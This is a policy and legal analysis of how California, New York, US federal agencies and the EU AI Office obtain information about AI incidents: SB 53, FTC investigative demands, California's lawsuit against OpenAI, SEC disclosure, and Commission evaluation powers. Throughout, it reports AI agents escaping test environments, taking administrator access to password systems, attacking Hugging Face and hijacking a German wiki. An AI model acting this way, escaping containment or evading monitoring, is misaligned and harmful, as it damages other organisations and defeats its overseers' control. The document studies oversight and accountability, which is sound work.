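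The request may also have served OpenAI's commercial interests. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had required substantial engineering work and delayed research. Darren Kimura, an AI company executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that smaller competitors might struggle with such costs. The details of any new rule therefore deserve close scrutiny, but monitoring is no less useful.

California's legislative session ended ten days after the request, apparently without an amendment to SB 53's incident definition. Newsom signed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, setting up a state framework for independent AI audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). On 18 September he also ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI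 safety plans*). The order cannot amend a statute, so lowering SB 53's reporting threshold would still require the legislature to act.

### The missing risk assessments

SB 53 lets each large developer write its own safety framework but requires the company to follow it. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) explains the complaint.

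In May OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirement. The framework says OpenAI will assess each new model in four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In each category the model is supposed to receive a tier from one to three, which determines the safeguards it needs. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards mentioned the tiers.

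OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. It had assessed these models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra that policy's highest rating for cyber risk. It called the older policy the foundation of its approach and said the new one explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements.

That answer is fair for cyber risk, where a reader can find an equivalent result under another name, but poor for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older policy does not assess. OpenAI either assessed Astra for loss of control and left the result out of its report, or did not carry out the assessment its framework describes. SB 53 appears to forbid both, since a transparency report must summarise the assessments a company makes under its framework. If a court treated each release as one violation, the maximum fine would be $3 million.

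The Midas Project could see that something was missing because OpenAI had said in advance what it would assess. Clinical trial registries expose overdue results in the same way. The weakness is that developers decide how much to promise. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." A company that commits to fewer assessments has fewer to miss, so strict enforcement could encourage vaguer frameworks unless the state also sets minimum standards.

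Official action against OpenAI has centred on the Hugging Face hack. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating the company in September and later subpoenaed it (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). He sued in November, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). Neither the investigation nor the lawsuit appears to respond to the complaint about the missing tiers.

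### Models that never leave the company

The Midas Project could examine the system cards because OpenAI had released the models. Under both state laws, a developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which means giving a third party access to it. A company can use a model internally for years without publishing a report.

Both laws do cover internal use in other ways. A company's framework must explain how the company reviews risks and safeguards before it uses a model "extensively" internally, and the quarterly summaries cover risks from internal use. Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines "extensively". The word could refer to how long staff have used the model, how much work it does or how far the company relies on the results.

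The timing of disclosures also suits products better than internal tools. As under the EU's code of practice, the company sets its own criteria for which changes count, so small daily changes to an internal model may never trigger a new disclosure. The next quarterly summary should describe their combined effect, but the state will not receive the underlying test data.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues (2026), describes the same design more favourably. SB 53 lets companies choose and document their safety practices because they have most of the expertise, and gives government bodies a role in verifying their claims. Singer and colleagues accept that California still needs to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Kwon and Casper doubt the verification part altogether, because they found nothing in either state's law that allows the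 summaries to be checked independently.

Kwon and Casper's deeper objection is that a regulator may have to establish its authority using information it cannot demand without that authority. Normally a regulator first shows that a company falls under a law, then demands documents, and finally checks whether the company has complied. For an unreleased model, showing that the law applies may depend on how much computing power went into training, what the model can do and how staff use it. Only the company knows these things, and the regulator cannot demand this information until it has shown that the law applies. Their clearest example is the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

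This is less of an obstacle than it sounds when the developer is one of California's best known. The state needs little, if any, secret evidence to establish that SB 53 covers OpenAI, but it does not have a list of the models OpenAI has not released or the tests the company is running on them.

The problem is more serious for a company that has no product on sale. It might raise billions of dollars from investors and train a model with well over 10²⁶ operations, yet have almost no revenue. Unless it had an affiliate with enough revenue, it would not be a large developer, so it would not have to send quarterly summaries. It would not have to publish a transparency report either, because it had released nothing. SB 53 would require it to report a critical safety incident, but the state could not fine it under that law for failing to do so. A revenue threshold spares small businesses, but a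 model used only in-house may not produce any revenue.

By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions, taking into account whether outsiders can verify which companies are covered. Only the legislature can act on its advice.

### Registration or incident reports?

New York's registration rule solves part of this problem. A large developer must file a statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, so the regulator does not have to discover the company first. The regulator can also check other filings against the list of registered companies and see which ones have not sent a quarterly summary.

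The register lists companies, however, and contains little about their internal models. It will also omit any company that wrongly decides it is not covered. Incident reports are more specific. In California, companies must state in them whether the incident involved internal use, so a report could reveal a model the state did not know about. But companies file these reports only after something has gone wrong, and only if they have noticed the event and decided that it meets the definition.

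| Tool | What the regulator learns | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Register of developers | Which companies say they are covered | Their internal models, and companies that do not register |
| Register of models | Which models exist, including unreleased ones | How they behave after registration |
| Quarterly summaries | The company's view of its internal risks | The test data, and changes between summaries |
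| Incident reports | That a particular failure occurred | Near misses, unnoticed failures and normal operation |

A regulator would not have learned of the Hugging Face hack from either tool in its present form. A register of developers would have listed OpenAI, which everyone knew about, and the incident fell below California's reporting threshold. Registering individual models, as Casper and colleagues have proposed, would at least have let officials ask about a particular model's tests before its release. Registration therefore seems the better way to give a regulator authority, but the regulator also needs incident reports to learn when to use it, because a list of models does not show which one has just escaped.

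Kwon and Casper set out several ways to strengthen these tools without choosing among them. A law could apply whenever a company relies on a model for important work or gives it access to sensitive systems. That would fit the risk well, but regulators would depend on the company to describe how it uses the model. The law could instead apply once a model has used a certain amount of computing power in operation, which is easier to verify but may not track danger closely. Regulators could also receive the underlying test data, inspect logs of changes to a model, or block a company's public releases until its internal models comply.

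Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes two California bills, introduced on 7 December 2026, that adopt similar ideas. AB 1 would require developers to assess severe threats before using a model internally, and the state would assign independent evaluators to large developers. SB 27 would require monthly, independently verified reports on how developers divide their computing power between research, reducing risk and serving customers. These figures might point to a large internal project that a company had not disclosed. Both bills would let the Office of Emergency Services intervene directly. Under AB 1, for example, it could suspend a model's use.

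### Would federal law replace the state rules?

No federal law generally requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour when they discover it. According to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), a company that sees something alarming in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it unless the event also involves a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers or falls under an industry-specific rule.

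One proposal in Congress, which its sponsor called a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", would require companies to report dangerous behaviour by their AI systems, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Since reporting would not depend on an injury, the bill could cover cases like Hugging Face that SB 53 misses. Another proposal, in the Senate, would impose a *duty of care*, requiring developers to take reasonable steps to prevent their systems from causing harm. The commerce secretary could demand evidence that they had done so. This could include a company's safety records even if no incident had occurred, although officials would still need to know what to ask for.

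Either kind of federal duty could coexist with state law. A developer can send one report to the federal government and another to California, and state rules normally survive unless Congress overrides them or a company cannot obey both. The two proposals' effect on state law would therefore depend on whether their final text included an override.

Newsweek reports that a separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would create a federal framework and block, for three years, state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December. It would probably block much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, particularly the rules on internal models. General laws, such as the consumer protection statutes that states used against Meta, would be more likely to survive because they do not single out AI development.

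California could also lose its incident reports without a federal override. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer could then declare that it will follow the federal rule instead, even if that rule does not require it to send anything to California. The state could still seek a fine if a large developer broke the federal rule, but it might have to rely on the federal government to learn of an incident.

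## Subpoenas, the California lawsuit and securities filings

California said the Hugging Face hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, but within four months of OpenAI admitting its role, the state had subpoenaed the company and sued it under much older laws. Those laws apply to nearly every business, so officials don't have to show that a company is a frontier developer or that an event was a critical safety incident. They still need a reason to start asking questions, which the hack provided.

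The first demands had no legal force. On 3 August 2026, 15 states called on OpenAI to be transparent about the hack (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Three weeks later, Alabama announced a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A company that ignores a subpoena can be taken to court.

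### How a civil investigative demand works

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main US consumer protection law, section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. Merken and Scarcella explain that section 5 could apply to an AI company that conceals known security weaknesses or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards. Section 20 of the Act lets the FTC issue a civil investigative demand before any lawsuit if it has reason to believe someone holds relevant information. The commissioners must first authorise the investigation, and the demand must state what conduct the FTC is investigating and which law may apply.

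A demand can require documents, physical objects, written answers and testimony under oath. The FTC can also send one to an outsider it doesn't suspect of anything, such as a supplier. Someone at the company must swear that it has handed over every document the demand covers. Anyone who swears falsely risks prosecution, so a deliberate omission is more dangerous, but the sworn statement would not have shown EPA that DuPont's 1997 answer left out the blood results.

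A company that objects must first discuss the demand with FTC staff, who can drop questions, accept a sample of documents or extend the deadline. Companies usually get some relief this way. If that fails, the company can petition the FTC to narrow or cancel the demand, normally within 20 days of receiving it. It can argue that the demand is too broad, costs too much to answer or falls outside the agency's authority. The commissioners who authorised the investigation also decide the petition, and they rarely grant one. Petitions and rulings normally go on the public record, so a company that wants to keep an investigation quiet has a reason to negotiate.

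If a company refuses a demand for information, the FTC cannot punish it and has to ask a federal court to order compliance. The company risks penalties for contempt only if it then disobeys the court. Under *United States v. Morton Salt*, a 1950 Supreme Court decision, the judge asks whether the agency has authority to investigate the subject, whether the demand is definite enough and whether the information is reasonably relevant. The agency doesn't need evidence of a violation, and may investigate just to satisfy itself that there hasn't been one. A demand for records of every security incident can therefore cover incidents the FTC doesn't know about. A company can still delay disclosure for months by making the agency go to court.

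Information the FTC obtains this way is exempt from public records requests. The agency may give it to Congress, share it with other law enforcement agencies that promise to keep it confidential, or use it in court. The public usually learns what the FTC found only if the agency sues or announces a settlement. In July 2023 the Washington Post published a leaked 20-page demand in which the FTC asked OpenAI about false statements ChatGPT had made about people, among other things, but the leak did not include OpenAI's answers.

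### The demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026 the FTC began the investigation that led to its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026), the investigation became public on 30 September, a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House. The FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands on 14 October. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that each was more than 50 pages long and asked for marketing materials and documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* but said little else, so the details of their length and scope come from one unnamed source.

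The FTC requested marketing materials because proving deception requires comparing what a company told customers with what it knew. An unflattering test result can become evidence if the company was advertising the opposite at the time, even though the result is not illegal in itself.

Curi's source also said that the FTC would send demands to other AI organisations and compel top executives to testify. Demands to outsiders could help the agency check whether the developers' answers are complete. For instance, it could request incident records from a company that builds tests for several developers and compare them with each developer's own. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that on 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic published the filing for its share offering the same day. If the two companies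 received the document demands on 14 October, they had until about 3 November to petition against them, unless FTC staff gave them longer.

A broad demand works less well for evidence the company hasn't examined. A company can search its incident reports and emails in weeks, but Anthropic had to use AI to search 481 million transcripts, and its first, smaller search missed an intrusion. The FTC can ask how a company searched, which would at least show where it hadn't looked.

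The White House has also tried to get such information without subpoenas. In early October a presidential task force on AI, which FTC chair Andrew Ferguson co-chairs, announced that all AI companies must immediately give notice of incidents and fix them. If binding, this requirement would be much broader than SB 53. But a task force cannot create penalties by announcement, so officials would probably need an existing law, a government contract or a new statute to enforce it.

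### California's two claims

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served his own subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. On 16 November he filed the lawsuit, titled *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, against the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, OpenAI Group PBC. The state makes its allegations "on information and belief", meaning that it believes them but may not have direct proof. No court has yet tested them.

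The first claim is that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about its testing, violating California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The table compares the assurances the state attributes to OpenAI with the state's allegations. The allegation about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes from Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint.

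| Subject | What OpenAI told the public, according to California | What California alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | It tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight | It ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped |
| Containment | Its test environments were secure enough to stop models from causing damage outside | The environment was flawed and exploitable |
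| Monitoring | It monitored its models robustly | It lacked the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for |
| Safeguards | It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed safeguards while training and testing |

The last allegation is weaker than it sounds. To learn how dangerous a model could be, a developer has to test it without the safeguards that would make it refuse. But testing without them makes secure containment and monitoring more important, so the other three allegations matter more.

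The second claim is that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that harms or endangers a whole community, such as polluting a river. The state argues that anyone with an internet-connected computer could be at risk if OpenAI loses control of its agents again. California courts have accepted some broad nuisance claims. In 2017 an appeal court upheld one against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The state must therefore show what OpenAI knew, and it says the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

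Like the states that sued Meta, California is relying mainly on the difference between what a company said publicly and what it knew internally. Such lawsuits give companies a reason to check their assurances. Like SB 53's safety frameworks, they also give companies a reason to promise less.

California wants the judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, end the alleged nuisance and give up profits from the conduct. It also wants the company to repay money that people and organisations lost, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. Each defendant could also have to pay up to $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both defendants, the total would be only $400,000. A court can instead count misleading statements. Johnson & Johnson had to pay California about $302 million for its marketing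 of pelvic mesh implants because courts counted many thousands of misleading marketing materials and messages. For OpenAI, an order to change how it tests models could be more expensive than penalties counted either way.

OpenAI said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It pointed to the technical report it had published, an independent report it had commissioned, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. The company is right that Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed intrusions too. That is a fair answer to the nuisance claim, which would seem to apply to any developer whose agents escape, but it is less relevant to the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI itself told the public.

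The two sides also appear to disagree about how OpenAI found out about the attack. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its published account, OpenAI says its own monitoring detected the attack. This matters because California's case relies partly on the claim that OpenAI's monitoring was poor. Internal messages from July could probably settle the question, and the state can now demand them through discovery.

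### How the public learned of more than 80 incidents

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Until then, outsiders had mostly learned of OpenAI's incidents one at a time, from victims, journalists, researchers or the company.

OpenAI's answer turned unknown withholding into known withholding for the incidents that nobody outside the company had heard of. Officials learned roughly how many there were and which company to ask, though they still did not know what had happened in most of them. The complaint then made this information public. The FTC may have received a similar answer, but it would normally have to keep it confidential unless it sued.

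OpenAI's total may include brief escapes that affected nobody, and the complaint's introduction does not define a loss of control. Another company that counted only successful intrusions would report fewer incidents even if its agents behaved the same way. Like Anthropic after its search, OpenAI also looks worse than companies that have not had to give a total.

Some of the incidents were serious. According to the complaint, as described in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), agents gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including the one that stores its passwords and keys. OpenAI also warned dozens of other organisations that its agents had entered their systems.

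Bonta's office says it asked for much more than a total. It says OpenAI refused to provide details of "the full universe of incidents" it knew about. The company answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to. The state sued 47 days after the September subpoena. That is a short time to collect and review complicated technical records, but a list of incidents OpenAI had already counted should have been much quicker to produce.

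Economic models of disclosure suggest that outsiders, who now know there are dozens of undescribed incidents, have reason to suspect that the worst are among them. OpenAI could correct that impression by describing the minor ones, but lawyers often advise defendants to say as little as possible. If OpenAI stays silent, the state can ask the judge to order it to answer, and the court can penalise it if it refuses. Some of those answers may stay under a protective order, so the state could learn the details of all 80 incidents well before the public does.

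### Duties to tell victims and investors

Subpoenas and lawsuits begin after officials become suspicious, but some general laws require companies to report without being asked. Merken and Scarcella note that all 50 US states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's agents reached some employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. In most states those details alone do not trigger the duty, because the breach must usually expose something like a bank account or Social Security number. The duty also generally falls on the organisation that holds the records. If that organisation does not notice an AI agent breaking in, it cannot warn anybody until the developer tells it.

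Companies with publicly traded shares have a separate duty to their investors. Under rules that the SEC adopted in 2023, they must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is *material*. They may not unreasonably delay that decision after discovering the incident. The disclosure must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the company's finances and operations. The US attorney general can allow a company to delay a disclosure that would endanger national security or public safety.

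The SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident limits the rule's use for AI incidents, because it covers only unauthorised events that endanger the company's own systems or the information on them. Lawmakers and regulators had in mind companies that are attacked, but in the Hugging Face case the developer's agents were the attackers. OpenAI's loss of administrator control over its own systems would fit the definition much better than the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems.

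The other limit is materiality. In securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Suppose an agent belonging to a developer worth $1 trillion copies a small hospital's patient records, and the developer expects to pay $20 million to put things right. This would be a disaster for the patients, but it would cost the developer 0.002% of its value. Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta were both public companies when their agents broke into other companies' computers in 2026, but incidents of that size could easily be immaterial to businesses so large.

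SEC staff have long said that even a small financial loss can be material, for example if it damages a company's reputation or leads to an investigation. After the response to the Hugging Face hack, a developer would struggle to argue that investors wouldn't care about a similar attack. But much of this harm arises only if outsiders find out. A company that expects an incident to stay secret may persuade itself that the incident is immaterial, in which case this rule doesn't require disclosure.

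### What became enforceable when Anthropic listed

Before a company first sells shares to the public, it must file a registration statement that describes the main risks of investing. Anthropic's filing of October 2026 devotes 90 pages to risk (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). In it, the company says its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It also warns that models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place (Associated Press, *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI*, 2026).

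These warnings describe what could happen and need not include any test results. Companies also have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of, because shareholders who were warned have a weaker case if they sue later. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI safety closely, found that Anthropic's filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). He found it more revealing about strategy. By his account, Anthropic plans to use AI to build better AI and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. This matters to investors and to anyone worried about how fast the technology is moving.

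Once the registration took effect and the shares began trading in November 2026, buyers could sue the company under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 over a material false or misleading statement in the registration statement, without proving that anyone there knew it was false. They could also sue if the document left out a material fact that SEC rules required. The deadline for suing is three years after the offering, so evidence that stays hidden for longer can't support such a claim, and DuPont kept its blood results from EPA for almost 20 years.

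A company's warning about a risk can mislead investors if the risk has already materialized. In 2018 Google found a software fault that had exposed the private data of users of its social network, Google+. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosing the fault would attract regulators. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in its next reports that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue over those reports because a reader would have taken the risk to be hypothetical, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Anthropic would face a similar argument if it warned investors that its safety measures might fall behind when it already knew of a serious case in which they had.

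Complete silence carries less legal risk for a company after its offering. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under the main federal rule against securities fraud, but must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. A company that has never commented on an unfavourable safety test may therefore not be liable under that rule for withholding it, even if investors would have wanted to know about it.

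As a listed company, Anthropic must also publish audited annual accounts and quarterly reports, and its chief executive and finance chief must personally certify them. It is now subject to the four-day rule and to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees of public companies who report suspected securities fraud to a manager, a federal agency or Congress. Unlike SB 53, the Act does not limit protection to staff who work on catastrophic risks. An engineer who maintains Anthropic's computers could be protected for reporting that the company had misled investors about an intrusion, but probably not for reporting a danger that investors had no reason to care about.

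Securities law can therefore reveal a danger to the public when that danger also threatens the company's value. The columnist Bhaskar Chakravorti argued in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026) that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and that AI needs a second prospectus to cover them. That prospectus would need a different legal test, because a harm can be very large for the people who suffer it and still cost the company almost nothing.

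## European access rights: the AI Act and the Digital Services Act

American officials investigating AI developers have mostly relied on general consumer protection law. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand a developer's documents and test its models. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 lets independent researchers obtain internal data from the largest online platforms, but researchers have no equivalent right over AI models.

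### What developers must have on file

Article 53 of the AI Act requires four documents from any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Open-source developers are exempt from two of them, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024).

| Document | Who can see it | Exemption for open-source models |
|---|---|---|
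| Technical documentation, covering the model's design, training process, data, computing power and test results | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Yes, unless the model poses systemic risk |
| Information for companies that build products on the model | Those companies | Yes, unless the model poses systemic risk |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | The AI Office can ask for it | No |
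| Summary of the training data | The public | No |

A developer can keep its technical documentation private until the AI Office asks for it. But the AI Act lists what the documentation must contain, so officials know it should exist and can notice if part of it is missing. EPA had no such list to check DuPont's answers against.

Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with *systemic risk*. The legal definition, given in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, covers risks that are specific to the most capable models and could spread widely and seriously affect health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and protect it from theft. According to Mishcon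 de Reya's *Article 55*, the developer must also assess and reduce risks from the model's development, sale or use, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then.

### What the code of practice adds

The Act does not specify how many days "undue delay" is or what a risk assessment should contain. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in such details. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act.

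For each new model with systemic risk, a signatory sends the AI Office a *model report*, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report describes the model, the tests and their results, and the safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. It also includes any reports by outside evaluators. The AI Office receives this information without having to ask for it, and in more detail than the public gets.

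The code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

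The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Unlike California's SB 53, the code requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt. A developer would therefore have to report a theft of model weights within five days, when officials might still be able to limit the damage. But like SB 53, the code sets no deadline for discovering an incident.

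By August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral had signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and persuade the AI Office in some other way that it does.

Kwon and Casper note that the code requires a model report only for models on the market. For internal systems, the AI Office has to rely mainly on the company's general safety framework, although incident reporting applies throughout a model's life.

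### One request, from question to fine

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission can escalate from requesting information to evaluating a model to requiring changes. The Commission has been able to compel developers to cooperate only since 2 August 2026.

Suppose a developer with annual worldwide turnover of €20 billion sells a model with systemic risk in Europe. The AI Office hears that the company's agents have been getting into other organisations' computers. A request might then go as follows:

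1. The AI Office invites the company to a "structured dialogue", an optional conversation before any formal demand.
2. The Commission sends a written request asking how many intrusions the company has recorded since January. Under the rule in the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the possible fines for a wrong answer.
3. The company's lawyers answer that there were three. The company remains responsible for the answer even though its lawyers sent it.
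4. An employee tells the AI Office, through its whistleblower channel, that the security team has nine intrusions on file. The Commission asks for the incident records and finds all nine.
5. The Commission opens formal proceedings and sends the company its preliminary findings. The company can see the evidence against it and has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages.
6. If the Commission concludes that the company gave the false answer intentionally or negligently, it can impose a fine, which the company can challenge in court.

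The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this company, 3% would be €600 million. The same maximum applies to giving a false answer and to breaching the AI Act's safety duties, so a company cannot count on a smaller penalty for lying to hide a breach. Under the DSA, by contrast, the maximum is 1% of turnover for false information and 6% for breaking the main rules.

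A developer that receives a request for information may initially be safer saying nothing than giving a false answer. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU, reports that the first requests were titled "Simple request for information" (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In EU competition law, a company can be fined for misleading the Commission in reply to a simple request but not for failing to reply. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a similar system for AI, in which the Commission must send a second request before it can fine a company for silence. Article 101 makes no such distinction, so a developer that ignored a first request would risk a fine.

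The example also depends on the employee coming forward. The AI Act gives the Commission no general power to search a developer's offices, although the DSA lets it inspect a platform's. Without the employee, the Commission might have accepted the answer of three.

The time limit on fines could also protect the company. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, gives the Commission five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as a new request, restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years excluding time spent in court. If the conduct continues, the five years begin only when it ends. A company whose false answer stayed hidden for six years would therefore argue that its offence ended when it replied, while the Commission would argue that the offence continued until the company corrected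 the answer. EPA and DuPont had the same disagreement over the blood results.

### Testing the model itself

If the documents are insufficient, the Commission can produce its own evidence. *Article 92* of the AI Act lets its AI Office evaluate a model to check that the developer is complying with the Act, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

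Under the implementing regulation, access can include the model's weights, its source code, the computers that run it and every level of access that the developer's own staff have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the evaluators' activity, as far as the evaluation requires. This would prevent the company from learning the test questions and training its model to pass.

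The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. It must consider whether they have had contracts with the developer, or any other, in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert who lacks independence or the necessary skills. The check on past contracts may exclude many of the best-qualified people, because few organisations can test frontier models and most of those have worked with developers.

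An evaluation shows what a model can do now, but a regulator also needs to know what it did in the past. Testing might reveal that a model readily breaks out of a secure environment, but only the developer's records would show how often it did so in July. The Commission has to request those records under Article 91.

Article 93 of the *EU AI Act* lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a model's risk if an evaluation raises serious concern. The Commission can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and it finds an apparent breach of the Act.

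### Who else sees the evidence

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and its experts to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only strictly necessary information and must delete it once they no longer need it. These protections address many of the usual objections to disclosure.

It also means that the public may not learn what the Commission has found. But under the implementing regulation, the Commission can make a company in formal proceedings justify each claim of confidentiality, supply a redacted copy and briefly describe what it has removed. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. The Commission can also disclose a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest in disclosure, after giving the company at least a week to object.

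### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that had not published a summary of their training data.

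These questions went beyond the summer's incidents, but the incidents soon became the focus. At a press briefing on 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could even recall a model "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

OpenAI has also filed an incident report about the German wiki that its agents had taken over. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the agents made about 18,000 posts there over two months. Regnier confirmed that the report had arrived but would not give the date, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay. They also cannot tell which of the code's deadlines applied, if any, because the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, and the code has no obvious deadline for a model that only behaves in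 unintended ways.

The two companies had also voluntarily given the Commission documents about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's intrusions. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On 9 October the Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of their models.

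The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic became more specific over time. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents resembles California's request for every incident OpenAI knew about, which the company had largely refused to answer. In the EU, an incomplete answer could itself lead to a fine of up to 3% of turnover.

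Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

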